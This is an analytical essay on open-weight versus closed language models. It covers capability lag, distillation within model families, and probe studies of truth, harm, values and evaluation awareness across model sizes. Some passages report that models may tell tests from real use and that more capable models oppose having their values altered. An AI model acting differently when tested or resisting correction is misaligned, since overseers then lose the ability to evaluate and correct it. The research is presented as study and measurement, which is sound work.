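K3 came out after Epoch's May analysis. Moonshot acknowledges that it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but the estimated lag depends heavily on the index used. scaling01 calculated a preliminary, unofficial ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2, which put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the US frontier at launch. The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite that gives more weight to agent tasks and short coding problems.

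In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi observes that K3's unofficial score is exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. K3 has 75% more total parameters than V4-Pro, but on this evidence the extra size did not put it above the trend set by smaller Chinese models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is 10.5 points above K3's unofficial score, or about nine months of progress at the usual pace. The general lag has therefore probably grown since May, unless a newer open-weight model has passed K3.

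All these lags are measured from public release. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months to release their models, and that Chinese developers use the time to keep improving on benchmarks. Open-weight models are further behind the closed developers' in-house models than the published lags suggest.

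scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and found that it reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos came out, with a 90% band of about nine to fourteen months. The forecast helps outside researchers who want to study such a model only if its developer publishes the weights.

### How can so much compute make so few months' difference?

Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 have nearly the same ECI, although K2.5 was trained with 1/86 of the compute and came out only six and a half months later. If compute alone determined capability, an 86-fold difference would amount to about 2.8 years of progress at the frontier, where training compute grows fivefold a year.

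But Grok 4 is an extreme case. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute, and Transformer reports a suspicion that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had. The elevenfold difference between GPT-5 and K2.5 is probably more representative, and that is still a large gap to close in under six months.

Better algorithms and data explain part of it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 5 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. Developers who follow the frontier also know from others' results which approaches are worth trying, so they waste less compute on ones that fail.

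Post-training, which the 6*ND* formula leaves out, explains another part. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch lists the May 2025 version of R1 with about 20% more total compute than V3 and a score 9 points higher. That difference is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The two models therefore have the same pre-training compute.

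Developers can also train their own models on a closed model's outputs, a form of distillation, or have the closed model grade their model's answers. Both methods let a developer benefit from compute that another company paid for. Anthropic has reported tracing distillation attempts to Chinese labs, but nobody outside the labs knows how much these attempts contributed. scaling01 notes that Chinese models began improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index between August and October 2025, but admits that this is poor evidence for distillation, since catching up may be easier than leading.

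The frontier is moving so fast that a lag of a few months can put open-weight models a whole generation behind. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

### Which yardstick suits a study of representations?

A researcher who plots probe error against size must extend the trend line to a closed system's position on the horizontal axis. Parameter counts can't provide that position while companies keep them secret, so the axis has to measure compute (or the loss achieved with it) or capability.

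Pre-training reduces a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. If a representation of permissibility forms because it helps with that prediction, two models with equal loss on the same text may well have similar representations. Within a family of models trained with the same recipe, compute is a fair substitute for loss, and developers can't inflate it by training for benchmarks. But compute is a poor substitute when recipes differ. For example, Llama 3.1 405B took 6.5 times as much compute as K2.5 and scores about 20 points lower, and few people would guess that Llama has the richer representations.

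Researchers can measure loss directly on open-weight models, though comparing models takes some care because they split text into tokens differently. They usually can't determine the loss of closed systems, because developers don't publish it and their interfaces rarely return all the probabilities needed to calculate it.

Outsiders can measure capability for both open and closed models, and a model that handles harder cases plausibly encodes distinctions that a weaker model lacks. But a score can change when the weights do not. In Epoch's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 when it answered directly and 142.4 when it could first write up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. That 4.4-point difference is more than half of the average gap between open and closed models. Distillation raises a similar problem, because a model trained to reproduce another's answers may compute them differently.

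ECI is also weak evidence about a model's values. The benchmarks that scaling01 used to score K3 cover mathematics, science, factual recall, chess puzzles and office work, among other things, but none of them tests moral judgment. A model could gain 8 points from better mathematics without any change in how it represents permissibility.

Loss, or compute within one family, is probably the most defensible axis for the ladder, with capability used only to place closed systems relative to it. For a permissibility probe, that capability should be close to permissibility, such as how well a model's ratings of several hundred acts agree with human ratings. Researchers can collect these ratings from open and closed models in the same way and see whether a closed system falls within the ladder's range or beyond it.

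Researchers can also test whether ECI or pre-training compute is the better predictor by using open-weight models on which the two disagree. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model but differ in capability. If a permissibility probe has the same error on both, the skills added in post-training didn't affect it, and ECI would be a misleading axis. If the error is lower on the more capable model, pre-training compute leaves out something that affects the probe.

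Whichever measure researchers choose, the lag of a few months applies to the best open-weight model, not to the families of different-sized models they actually use. Llama 3.1 405B is about 38 points below GPT-6 Astra, a gap of more than two and a half years at the recent pace. Newer dense models of around 30 billion parameters are probably much closer, since Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. The largest model in a recent family of small models may therefore be closer to the closed systems in capability than Llama is, although it is much further away in compute.

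## Do the models in one family differ only in size?

Models in one family usually differ in more than size. They often differ in how much text they were trained on relative to their size, in the shape of the network and in their training data. Many small models also learned part of their behavior from a larger model in the family. This matters most for research on values, since two models may have similar values only because one learned them from the other. In a few families the models differ almost only in size, but this is mostly true of the base versions.

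### Text, shape and data

Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens, which sounds like a fair comparison. But the amount of text per parameter is very different:

- 8B: 15 × 10¹² ÷ (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1,900 tokens per parameter
- 405B: 15 × 10¹² ÷ (405 × 10⁹) ≈ 37 tokens per parameter

The 8B model is far past the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and would probably gain little from more text. The 405B model is much closer to that ratio and could probably have learned more from a longer run. A plot of probe error against size may therefore understate what the extra parameters can do. Comparing the models at equal ratios wouldn't isolate the effect of size either, because the amount of text would then differ. An 8B model at 37 tokens per parameter would be trained on only 300 billion tokens, a fiftieth of the 405B model's total.

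In other families, the amount of training text varies too. Arcee trained its two smaller Trinity models on 10 trillion tokens and the largest on 17 trillion, Sirovatka and colleagues report. The largest model also has coarser experts, a new method for spreading tokens among them, and a larger multilingual corpus. DeepSeek trained its two models on similar amounts, 32 and 33 trillion tokens according to *DeepSeek-V4*, but the smaller one still got almost four times as much text per active parameter.

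Models can grow by adding layers or by widening the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, and the 405B model has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so depth and width both grow about fourfold. But depth doesn't always increase with size. In Pythia, an older research family, the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers and the 1-billion-parameter model has 16. A probe halfway through the layers is at layer 12 in the smaller model but at layer 8 in the larger one, which has done fewer steps of computation by that point.

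Developers also have a reason to give each size its own data mixture, because the best mixture may depend on model size. In tests for *K2-Horizon*, a 1.5B model had an average benchmark score of 40.5 with a mixture containing more instruction-style text, against 36.6 with one containing more web text. The developers forecast that the web-heavy mixture would do better for a model of about 31B. They used mixtures based on it for the small models as well, which makes the models in the family easier to compare but may have reduced the small models' performance.

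### Which small models learned from a larger sibling?

In ordinary pre-training, a model might be trained on the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally justified", which makes "justified" more likely after "morally". In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) supplies probabilities for the next word, perhaps 60% for "justified" and 30% for "wrong", and training moves the smaller model's (the student's) probabilities toward them. The student learns which word the teacher ranks first and how close the alternatives are. In a simpler version, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote.

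According to Alibaba's 2025 technical report on Qwen3, only the two largest models, the dense 32B and the sparse 235B-A22B, went through all four stages of post-training. The five smaller dense models and the 30B-A3B first trained on answers written by a teacher model. They then wrote their own answers, and training moved their next-token probabilities closer to those of the 32B or 235B model. Alibaba found that this method took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the full procedure.

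Google distills earlier, during pre-training. It trained the 2B and 9B models of Gemma 2 this way, but not the 27B. For Gemma 3, it used distillation at every size.

Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, or removing parts of the network, so they started with some of its weights. It then trained them using the probabilities of the 8B and 70B models as targets. The three Llama 3.1 models aren't fully independent either, since Meta used the 405B model to improve the smaller two in post-training.

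The word "distillation" in a report can refer to training in which the teacher is no larger than the student. DeepSeek, for example, first trains separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single model to match their probabilities. These teachers are useful because they are specialized.

### How copying can look like stability

Suppose a researcher fits a permissibility probe to each post-trained dense Qwen3 model, from 0.6B to 32B. The probe works about equally well on all six, and the models give the same verdict on nearly every act. The tempting conclusion is that the representation barely depends on size, so it probably exists in larger models too. The argument fails in stages:

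1. Five of the six models trained on the outputs of larger siblings. Alibaba's training pushed them toward agreement, whatever verdicts they would have reached without a teacher.
2. A model has to encode its verdict somewhere in order to express it. If the researcher trains the probes on the models' own verdicts, models with the same verdicts will give similar results, at least near the last layer.
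3. The six measurements are therefore not six independent tests. For anything the models learned in post-training, they may amount to little more than one.
4. The trend shows how well students of different sizes copy a teacher. A closed frontier system may have had no larger teacher, and the trend says little about what such a model would develop.

The researcher would learn more from a difference between models in the same family. If the 0.6B model gives the same verdicts as its teacher but encodes them differently, copying can't explain the difference, and size is a plausible cause.

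Models from other families help to separate the two explanations. K2-Horizon's 7B model has the same width and the same number of layers and attention heads as Qwen3-8B, because its developers copied that shape. A researcher could score several hundred acts with a probe on each of these two models and on Qwen3-32B, then compare the rankings. If Qwen3-8B's ranking is much closer to Qwen3-32B's than to K2-Horizon 7B's, shared training probably explains much of the similarity within Qwen3. This check is imperfect because Qwen3-32B wrote some of the mathematics text in K2-Horizon's training data.

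### Do base models avoid the problem?

Base models avoid only some of the distillation. The Qwen3 distillation took place in post-training, so it did not affect the base models. But Alibaba did not release base versions of the 32B and 235B-A22B models, so the released dense Qwen3 base models stop at 14B. The base versions of Gemma 3 and the small Llama 3.2 models do not avoid distillation, because it took place during pre-training.

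Training on text from models outside the family is harder to avoid. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in K2-Horizon's main pre-training corpus are synthetic, and other language models wrote most of that text. One source contains about 80 billion tokens of conversations on topics that include safety, with answers mostly from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. K2-Horizon models of different sizes could have learned from those answers to respond to harmful requests in the same way, before post-training began.

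Testing base models also misses many of the values that matter, because developers use post-training to set what an assistant will approve of or refuse to do. A base model continues text in the voices of many authors. If it assigns a high probability to "justified", that may only reflect how people usually write about the act.

It is better to measure each model before and after post-training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, did this with a 7B model from the OLMo 2 family. They compared the base model with versions saved after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and at the end of post-training. The model had to remember which item in a prompt belonged to which name, a task unrelated to values. They applied one probe unchanged to every version and refitted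 another for each, and the two probes' accuracy changed differently.

A study of values should use both an unchanged probe and a refitted one. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still there but post-training has changed how the model encodes it. A researcher who used only the unchanged probe could wrongly conclude that post-training had erased the information.

### Pythia and OLMo

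EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia in 2023 for this kind of comparison, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained every model on the same roughly 300 billion tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain why a representation changes between sizes. It also saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) during each run. None of the models was distilled from another model or post-trained.

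Pythia was carefully designed, but its models are small by current standards, and their tokens per parameter fall from about 4,300 in the smallest to 25 in the largest. Its files may also contain mistakes. Ravulapalli and Chadha left out the 2.8B model because they found duplicate weights, apparently among checkpoints that should have differed.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. OLMo 2 has four sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, with post-trained versions of each, so researchers can follow a value representation through post-training at several sizes. The models are less closely matched than Pythia's, because the amount of training text rises from about 4 trillion tokens to about 6 trillion across the sizes.

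### How clean a comparison does K2-Horizon allow?

K2-Horizon is the most useful of these families for comparing dense and sparse models, but only some of its six models match. In the table, SFT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. "Merged" means the developers trained several specialist models and combined their weights.

| Model | Layers | Vector width | Pre-training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Post-training |
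|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 28 | 1,536 | 5.0T | 5,700 | RL, merged, then distillation from several teachers |
| 3.7B | 36 | 2,560 | 21.9T | 5,800 | RL, merged, then SFT |
| 7B | 36 | 4,096 | 21.9T | 3,200 | RL, merged, then SFT |
| 32B | 64 | 5,120 | 21.9T | 680 | SFT only |
| 36B-A4B | 48 | 2,560 | 21.9T | 4,700 | SFT only |
| 375B-A23B | 61 | 6,144 | 15.1T | 640 | RL, merged, then SFT |

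The four middle models share a corpus, a token count and a batch size, so the best dense series runs from 3.7B to 32B, a factor of about 8.5. The 0.9B model doesn't belong in that series because it was trained on less than a quarter as much text and its tokenizer has a much smaller vocabulary.

After post-training, only two models in the dense series remain comparable, because the 3.7B and 7B models went through RL and the 32B did not. If a value representation differs in the finished 32B model, the missing RL stage could be the cause.

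Saved checkpoints help control for differences in text per parameter. The 3.7B model had seen 680 tokens per parameter after about 2.6 trillion tokens, 12% of the way through its run. A researcher can compare a checkpoint from around that point with the 32B model at the end of pre-training, and then compare the two final versions. In most families, an early checkpoint is a poor substitute for a shorter run because its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is still high, whereas the rate would have fallen by the end of a shorter run. In this family, the developers kept the rate constant from the end of a short warm-up until pre-training ended, so the comparison is fairer.

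K2-Horizon allows two good comparisons between dense and sparse models. The first is between the sparse 36B-A4B and the dense 3.7B. They have similar active parameter counts and the same residual stream width and learning rate, and they trained on identical batches of text at every step. Their post-training differs, so they are best compared at the end of pre-training. The second is between the 36B-A4B and the dense 32B, which have similar total parameter counts. They trained on the same corpus in a different order, but they had the same kind of post-training, with about 270 billion tokens of SFT, so researchers can compare them as finished assistants.

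Neither pair isolates sparsity completely, because the 36B-A4B has two unusual attention components. One is Mixture-of-Value Attention. An attention layer moves information between tokens in vectors called "values", which most models compute with one set of weights per layer. The 36B-A4B selects 4 of 64 sets for each token, so its attention is sparse as well. The other component scales each number that attention produces up or down.

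If a permissibility probe behaves differently in the 36B-A4B, the cause could be the experts, the attention or the different number of layers. If it behaves the same, that is fairly good evidence that none of these matters much for the representation being probed.

Comparing the 375B-A23B with the 36B-A4B can't settle the question, because they differ in more than size. The larger model lacks both attention components, was trained on less text, and began training before the developers had finished preparing the data. They chose its later data mixture to bring the overall mix into line with the other models'.

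In the developers' safety tests, average scores for refusing harmful requests fell from 0.976 in the 375B model to 0.873 in the 0.9B. Size may well explain much of that drop, but the two models also differ in training text, vocabulary and post-training, and the effects of those differences could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. In the better-matched pair, the overall safety scores were 0.895 for the 36B-A4B and 0.885 for the dense 32B. This suggests that the sparse design made little difference to how safely the models answered, though they could still reach those answers through different internal representations.

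## What has been found by measuring internal representations at several sizes?

Probes for truth, harm and similar properties get steadily better as models grow, at least up to 72 billion parameters. Within a model family, the improvement is regular enough to predict how well probes will work on the next larger model, but it is several times faster in some families than in others. Results conflict on whether models can tell a test from real use. Evidence on values themselves is more limited. More capable models make more consistent choices, and probes predict those choices better, but one of the most detailed studies of value directions compared models of roughly the same size, so it shows little about the effect of size.

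### Safety probes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and Wei built six datasets of their own because public ones left too little room for a larger model to do visibly better. On many public datasets, a probe gets nearly everything right after 32 examples, often because single words reveal the label.

The examples are minimal pairs, two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair, Bruce Darnell served in either the US Army (true) or the US Marine Corps (false). In another, someone asks which home printer makes either passable twenty-pound notes or passable stage money. The other tasks are to detect an assistant agreeing with a false claim, a text breaking a stated policy, and a harmful request hidden in a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training) or in a document that an AI agent reads.

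The harm probe tests only for information about what people call harmful, because none of these labels records the probed model's own classification of a request.

Wu and Wei used two kinds of probe. The simple one reads the last token at one layer, like the permissibility probe described earlier. The other, which they call CC++, reads every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. On a 7-billion-parameter model, CC++ has 100,352 weights and the simple probe has 3,584. The results below are for CC++ unless stated otherwise.

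With a million training labels on the truth task, probe error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. On logarithmic axes the seven models lie close to a straight line, which means that error follows a power law:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^(−*α*)

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. *A* is the predicted error at 1 billion parameters, here 0.15, and *α* sets how steeply the error falls with size, here 0.22. For the 72B model the formula gives 0.15 × 72^(−0.22) ≈ 0.059, close to the measured 0.056. Each doubling in size multiplies the predicted error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. No model's measured error is more than 0.012 from the predicted value.

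It is less clear what improves. A probe can't separate the true statement about Darnell from the false one if the model never learned where he served. Larger models know more facts, so the probe's error could fall even if every model encoded truth equally well. Error also falls along a straight line on the harm task, where this explanation is less convincing because telling banknotes from stage money takes no rare knowledge.

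### Why the number of labels matters

Wu and Wei trained each probe on 32 to a million labels. With few labels every probe was close to guessing, and with many it leveled off near the floor *E*(*N*). Larger models reached their floor sooner. The formula for this is

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* ÷ (*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *D* is the number of labels. The probe starts at an error of 0.5, and the final fraction is the share of the distance to the floor that it still has to cover. *B* is a constant, 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the truth task. Because *D* is multiplied by √*N*, one label does more work on a larger model. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway to its floor and the 72B model needed 240.

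Studies of moral judgment often have only a few hundred labels. With 300, the formula gives an error of 0.48 on the 0.5B model and 0.31 on the 72B model, although their floors are 0.17 and 0.06. The probe would work on both models with enough labels, but with 300 it would barely beat guessing on the small one and work moderately well on the large one. A researcher might then mistakenly conclude that the representation emerges with scale.

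These numbers are only a rough guide to other studies. The formula differs from the Qwen2.5 measurements by 0.03 on average and by 0.115 at most, and minimal pairs are harder than most test sentences. The simple probe also approaches its error floor with fewer labels. Still, a researcher who has only a few hundred labels should vary the number of labels used at each model size and check whether the error has stopped falling.

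### How much do families differ?

A size law of the same form fits all five families, but the slopes are very different. The last column of the table is calculated from the one before it.

| Family | Base models probed | Each doubling multiplies error by | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | about 6 times |
| Gemma 4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | 0.79 | about 8 times |
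| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | about 23 times |
| OLMo 3 | 2, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | about 60 times |
| Ministral 3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.93 | about 750 times |

The OLMo 3 row has only two models, so it can't confirm a power law. But the difference between Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3 (a family from Mistral) is too large to ignore. Training could explain part of it. For example, small models distilled from a larger one may encode a property better than their size would otherwise allow, which would make the family's slope look flatter.

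Error fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, with both kinds of probe, though how steeply it fell was less consistent. The fit was loosest for policy violations, where the Qwen2.5 models were 0.016 from the fitted line on average, possibly because some of the labels came from human votes and AI judgments, which were less reliable.

Wu and Wei also probed 39 more models, including five sparse models and 16 post-trained ones. The post-trained Qwen2.5 models had lower errors than the base models at all seven sizes, and a slightly steeper slope (*α* = 0.30 against 0.27, with the simple probe and up to 100,000 labels). This suggests that post-training does not destroy the pattern, at least for truth. A permissibility probe might behave differently, because developers mostly don't use post-training to change which facts a model represents as true.

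For a given model size, error also fell as pre-training continued. A family's slope therefore reflects both the size of its models and how long the developer trained each one, but the scaling law accounts only for parameter count.

### Predicting the next model in a family

A curve that fits existing data well may still predict badly, so Wu and Wei fitted the size law to at least the three smallest models in a family and used it to predict the error of the next larger one. This required at least four sizes, which only Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 had. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest fitted models, with error on a linear scale, was within 0.02 in only 54% of cases.

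Fitting the law to more model sizes improved its predictions. On Qwen2.5, 7 of 12 predictions were within 0.02 when the fit used three models, and 10 of 12 when it used six. This is good evidence that the law holds for the next larger model in a family. But a miss of 0.02 is more than a third of the 72B model's error, and the next model in these families is usually only two or three times larger, so predictions far beyond the tested sizes need a separate justification.

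The laws were also useful for choosing a probe. Using the Qwen2.5 models up to 14B, Wu and Wei predicted that CC++ would overtake the simple probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and it did so at 9,100.

### Properties that scale less neatly

In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models, again up to about 72 billion parameters, to predict the difficulty of mathematics and coding problems. They scored how well each probe's ranking of problems matched the true ranking, with 1 as a perfect match, and fitted a power law to the gap between the score and 1. For competition problems with human difficulty ratings, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.89, but the exponent was only 0.045, which means each doubling in model size closed about 3% of the gap, compared with 14% on Wu and Wei's truth task.

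The fit was also weak. Size explained 40% of the variation between models on the competition problems and 12% on school mathematics problems, whose difficulty scores came from the success rates of other language models. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted one line to models from several families, including versions specialized for mathematics or code. If families have slopes as different as those in the table, a single line will fit them badly even if the models in each family closely follow a line of their own.

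A probe's accuracy may also rise once and then level off. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's memory task, each prompt paired six names with six items. After training, the probe's accuracy was at or barely above the one in six expected from guessing on the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 65% and 71% on the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion. Whether size appears to matter therefore depends on which models are tested, since accuracy jumps between 410 million and 1 billion parameters but barely changes from there to 6.9 billion.

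### Can larger models tell when someone is testing them?

Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and a model that has it may answer a moral questionnaire differently from how it would otherwise act.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that evaluation awareness follows a power law from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they took the difference between the average representations of test-like prompts and of prompts that resembled ordinary use, and used it as a direction, as Cho and colleagues did for morality. They then scored 400 other prompts along these directions and recorded the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5.

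The evidence for a law was weak. The authors count 15 models but name only ten outside the Qwen family, and among the non-Qwen families only Gemma 3 had more than two sizes. Most of the trend therefore comes from comparing different families. The text gives no exponent or measure of fit. Gemma 3 27B departed from the trend. Qwen2.5 didn't show the expected increase, and the authors left it out because they suspected that its training data included test material. Formatting also affected the signal, which was much stronger in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

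Manek (2026) followed up on the earlier work by looking more closely within model families in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*. He used nearly the same method on 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5, which the earlier work had left out. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. In the table, a depth of 0 is the start of the network and 1 is its last layer.

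| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
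| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

AUROC does not rise steadily with model size. Qwen2.5 improves up to 3B, drops at 7B and then partly recovers. Gemma 2 gets worse at each step, and one of the smallest models has the best score. With 400 prompts, the random error on each AUROC is roughly 0.02 to 0.03, so Gemma's decline and the drop at Qwen2.5 7B are probably real, but the difference between the 14B and 32B models may not be. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorized the test prompts and found none, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

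The best layer also changes with model size. In Qwen2.5 it is at the end of the network at 1.5B and 3B but in the first few layers at 14B and 32B, and in Gemma 2 it is much earlier at 27B than at 9B. Llama 3.2 shows no such shift, although a comparison of two sizes this close together could easily miss one. Chaudhary and colleagues had also found very early peaks, at layer 2 in Qwen2.5 32B and layer 3 in Gemma 3 27B.

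Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the context of a prompt more abstractly, so that a probe can read it in earlier layers. It seems at least as likely that the probe is mostly detecting vocabulary, because a model has done little to combine the words of a prompt after one or two layers, and the score is an average over all the prompt's tokens. Manek notes that researchers would have to intervene on the activations to find out what the early signal does.

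It is unclear why Qwen2.5 gives a clean line in Wu and Wei's study but an uneven one in Manek's. The difference may come from the property being measured, but the probes also differ. Wu and Wei fitted theirs to up to a million examples of the same kind as the test examples. Manek derived his from 203 pairs of prompts in one format and tested them on a dataset in another. A direction that carries over poorly to a new format can score worse on a larger model even if that model distinguishes tests from real use well. Manek's results are therefore strong evidence against a universal law for this measurement, but weaker evidence about what the models encode.

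### Preferences and values

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring values. They listed 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 18 open-weight and 5 closed models which of two they would prefer. They asked about each pair several times in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

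They then tested whether a single scale could explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome gets an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) ÷ √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the property right has 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot in Φ(1), or 84%, of cases.

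In larger models, the scale predicted choices better and contradictions were rarer. A model that chose at random would contradict itself in a quarter of all triples, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, or the reverse. The largest models did so in fewer than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues mostly plot their results against scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, so these are trends in capability more than in parameter count. This makes them harder to interpret, because the preference questions are also multiple choice. A small model that always answers "A" looks indifferent between all outcomes once its answers are averaged over both orders of the options. Some of the increase in coherence may therefore come from getting better at answering multiple-choice questions.

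The team also trained linear probes on the open-weight models. They used the probes to predict each outcome's utility from the activations for that outcome alone, then tested whether the predicted utilities reproduced the model's choices between pairs. Accuracy at the best layer rose with scale. This is one of the most direct measurements of a value representation across sizes, because it targets the model's own preferences, unlike Wu and Wei's harm probe.

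The rise in probe accuracy is tied to the rise in coherence, though. If a small model chooses almost at random, a probe has little to predict, and the probe's accuracy has to be low however the model represents the outcomes. It is more informative to compare the probe with utilities fitted directly to the same model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues report that the probe approaches the accuracy of the fitted utilities as scale increases, which suggests that preferences become easier to read from the activations as well as more consistent.

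More capable models also had preferences more similar to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause, and distillation between companies could contribute. The sample includes closed models, so there is some reason to expect a closed system's choices to resemble those of capable open ones. But more capable models were more opposed to having their values altered and less attracted to coercive power, so a value measured in small models may not persist in larger ones even when coherence does.

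Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, looked more closely at individual value directions. Each of their 225 scenarios offers two legitimate actions, one more obedient and one more independent, or one more religious and one more secular. They trained probes on four open-weight models to predict the model's choice from its activations. The largest was Gemma 2 9B, and the others, Qwen3-8B and the Russian models T-lite and a-vibe, were close to it in size. The study therefore doesn't compare models across a wide range of sizes, but it is useful for judging studies that do.

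The Gemma probe was right 96.7% of the time on obedience and independence, but Gemma chose the same side so often that predicting that side every time would have been right 90% of the time. T-lite's probe on religious and secular choices is much better evidence, because it was right 93.3% of the time, against 53.3% for the constant guess. All the accuracies are probably somewhat too high, because each probe had only 60 scenarios and the researchers picked the best layer on those same scenarios.

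The probe beat the constant guess by 7 to 40 percentage points across the four models and two kinds of value. If models of nearly equal size differ this much, a comparison with one model at each size and 60 scenarios could easily show a trend unrelated to size.

### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe shows that a property can be read from a model's activations, but the model may still not act on it. At the end of its training, Pythia 1.4B got 272 of 400 questions wrong in one version of Ravulapalli and Chadha's memory task, but the probe picked the right item in 225 of those cases. Similarly, a permissibility probe might read "wrong" from a model that then writes "justified".

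When a model answers incorrectly, its output may still contain the information needed for the right answer. A model scores every possible next token, and the pattern of scores can reveal the right item even when another item has the top score. In a separate test, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained one decoder on Pythia 1.4B's final internal state and another on its scores for the candidate answers. On the questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the first decoder had no detectable advantage over the second.

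Ravulapalli and Chadha corrected 174 of 271 errors by pushing the model's activations toward the item the probe had picked, while a random push of the same strength corrected 21. The direction clearly affects the answer, but as they point out, this doesn't show that the model relies on that direction when its activations are left unchanged.

If inserting a direction into a model changes its choices, that doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Didenko and colleagues compared T-lite's direction for religious and secular choices with Qwen3-8B's and found a cosine similarity of 0.006, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Inserting T-lite's direction into Qwen3-8B still changed the choice in all nine scenarios they tested, although Qwen3-8B's own direction can also change its choices. Inserting Qwen3-8B's direction into T-lite changed the choice in one of nine.

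Kutluozen and colleagues propose measuring how prominent a property is by running the prediction backwards, from the property to the activations. In their simulation, two trained networks allowed a perfect linear readout of the hidden variables, but those variables explained 99% of the variation in one network's activations and 78% in the other's. In a wide untrained network, where the readout was also nearly perfect, they explained about 20%. Permissibility would explain only a small share of the variation in any language model, because the model has much else to encode. But if that share grew from one model size to the next, that would be better evidence of a strengthening representation than a falling probe error alone.

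### Is it the same representation at every size?

Wu and Wei trained a new probe for every model, so the 7B and 72B models could encode harm in quite different ways and still fall on the same straight line in a plot of probe error.

The probes' directions are hard to compare across model sizes because larger models usually have wider residual streams, so their directions have different numbers of components. Even at equal width, separately trained models number their dimensions arbitrarily, and the same representation could appear in each with its axes rotated. Didenko and colleagues compared directions between three models of equal width. Five of the six similarities were about what random directions would give, but this doesn't show that the models represent values differently.

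Researchers can rotate one model's activations to match another's as closely as possible before comparing them. When Didenko and colleagues did this to compare Gemma with the other three models, the similarities ranged from −0.43 to 0.78. But they had only 60 scenarios and kept 59 dimensions, and a rotation with that much freedom can create a match where none exists.

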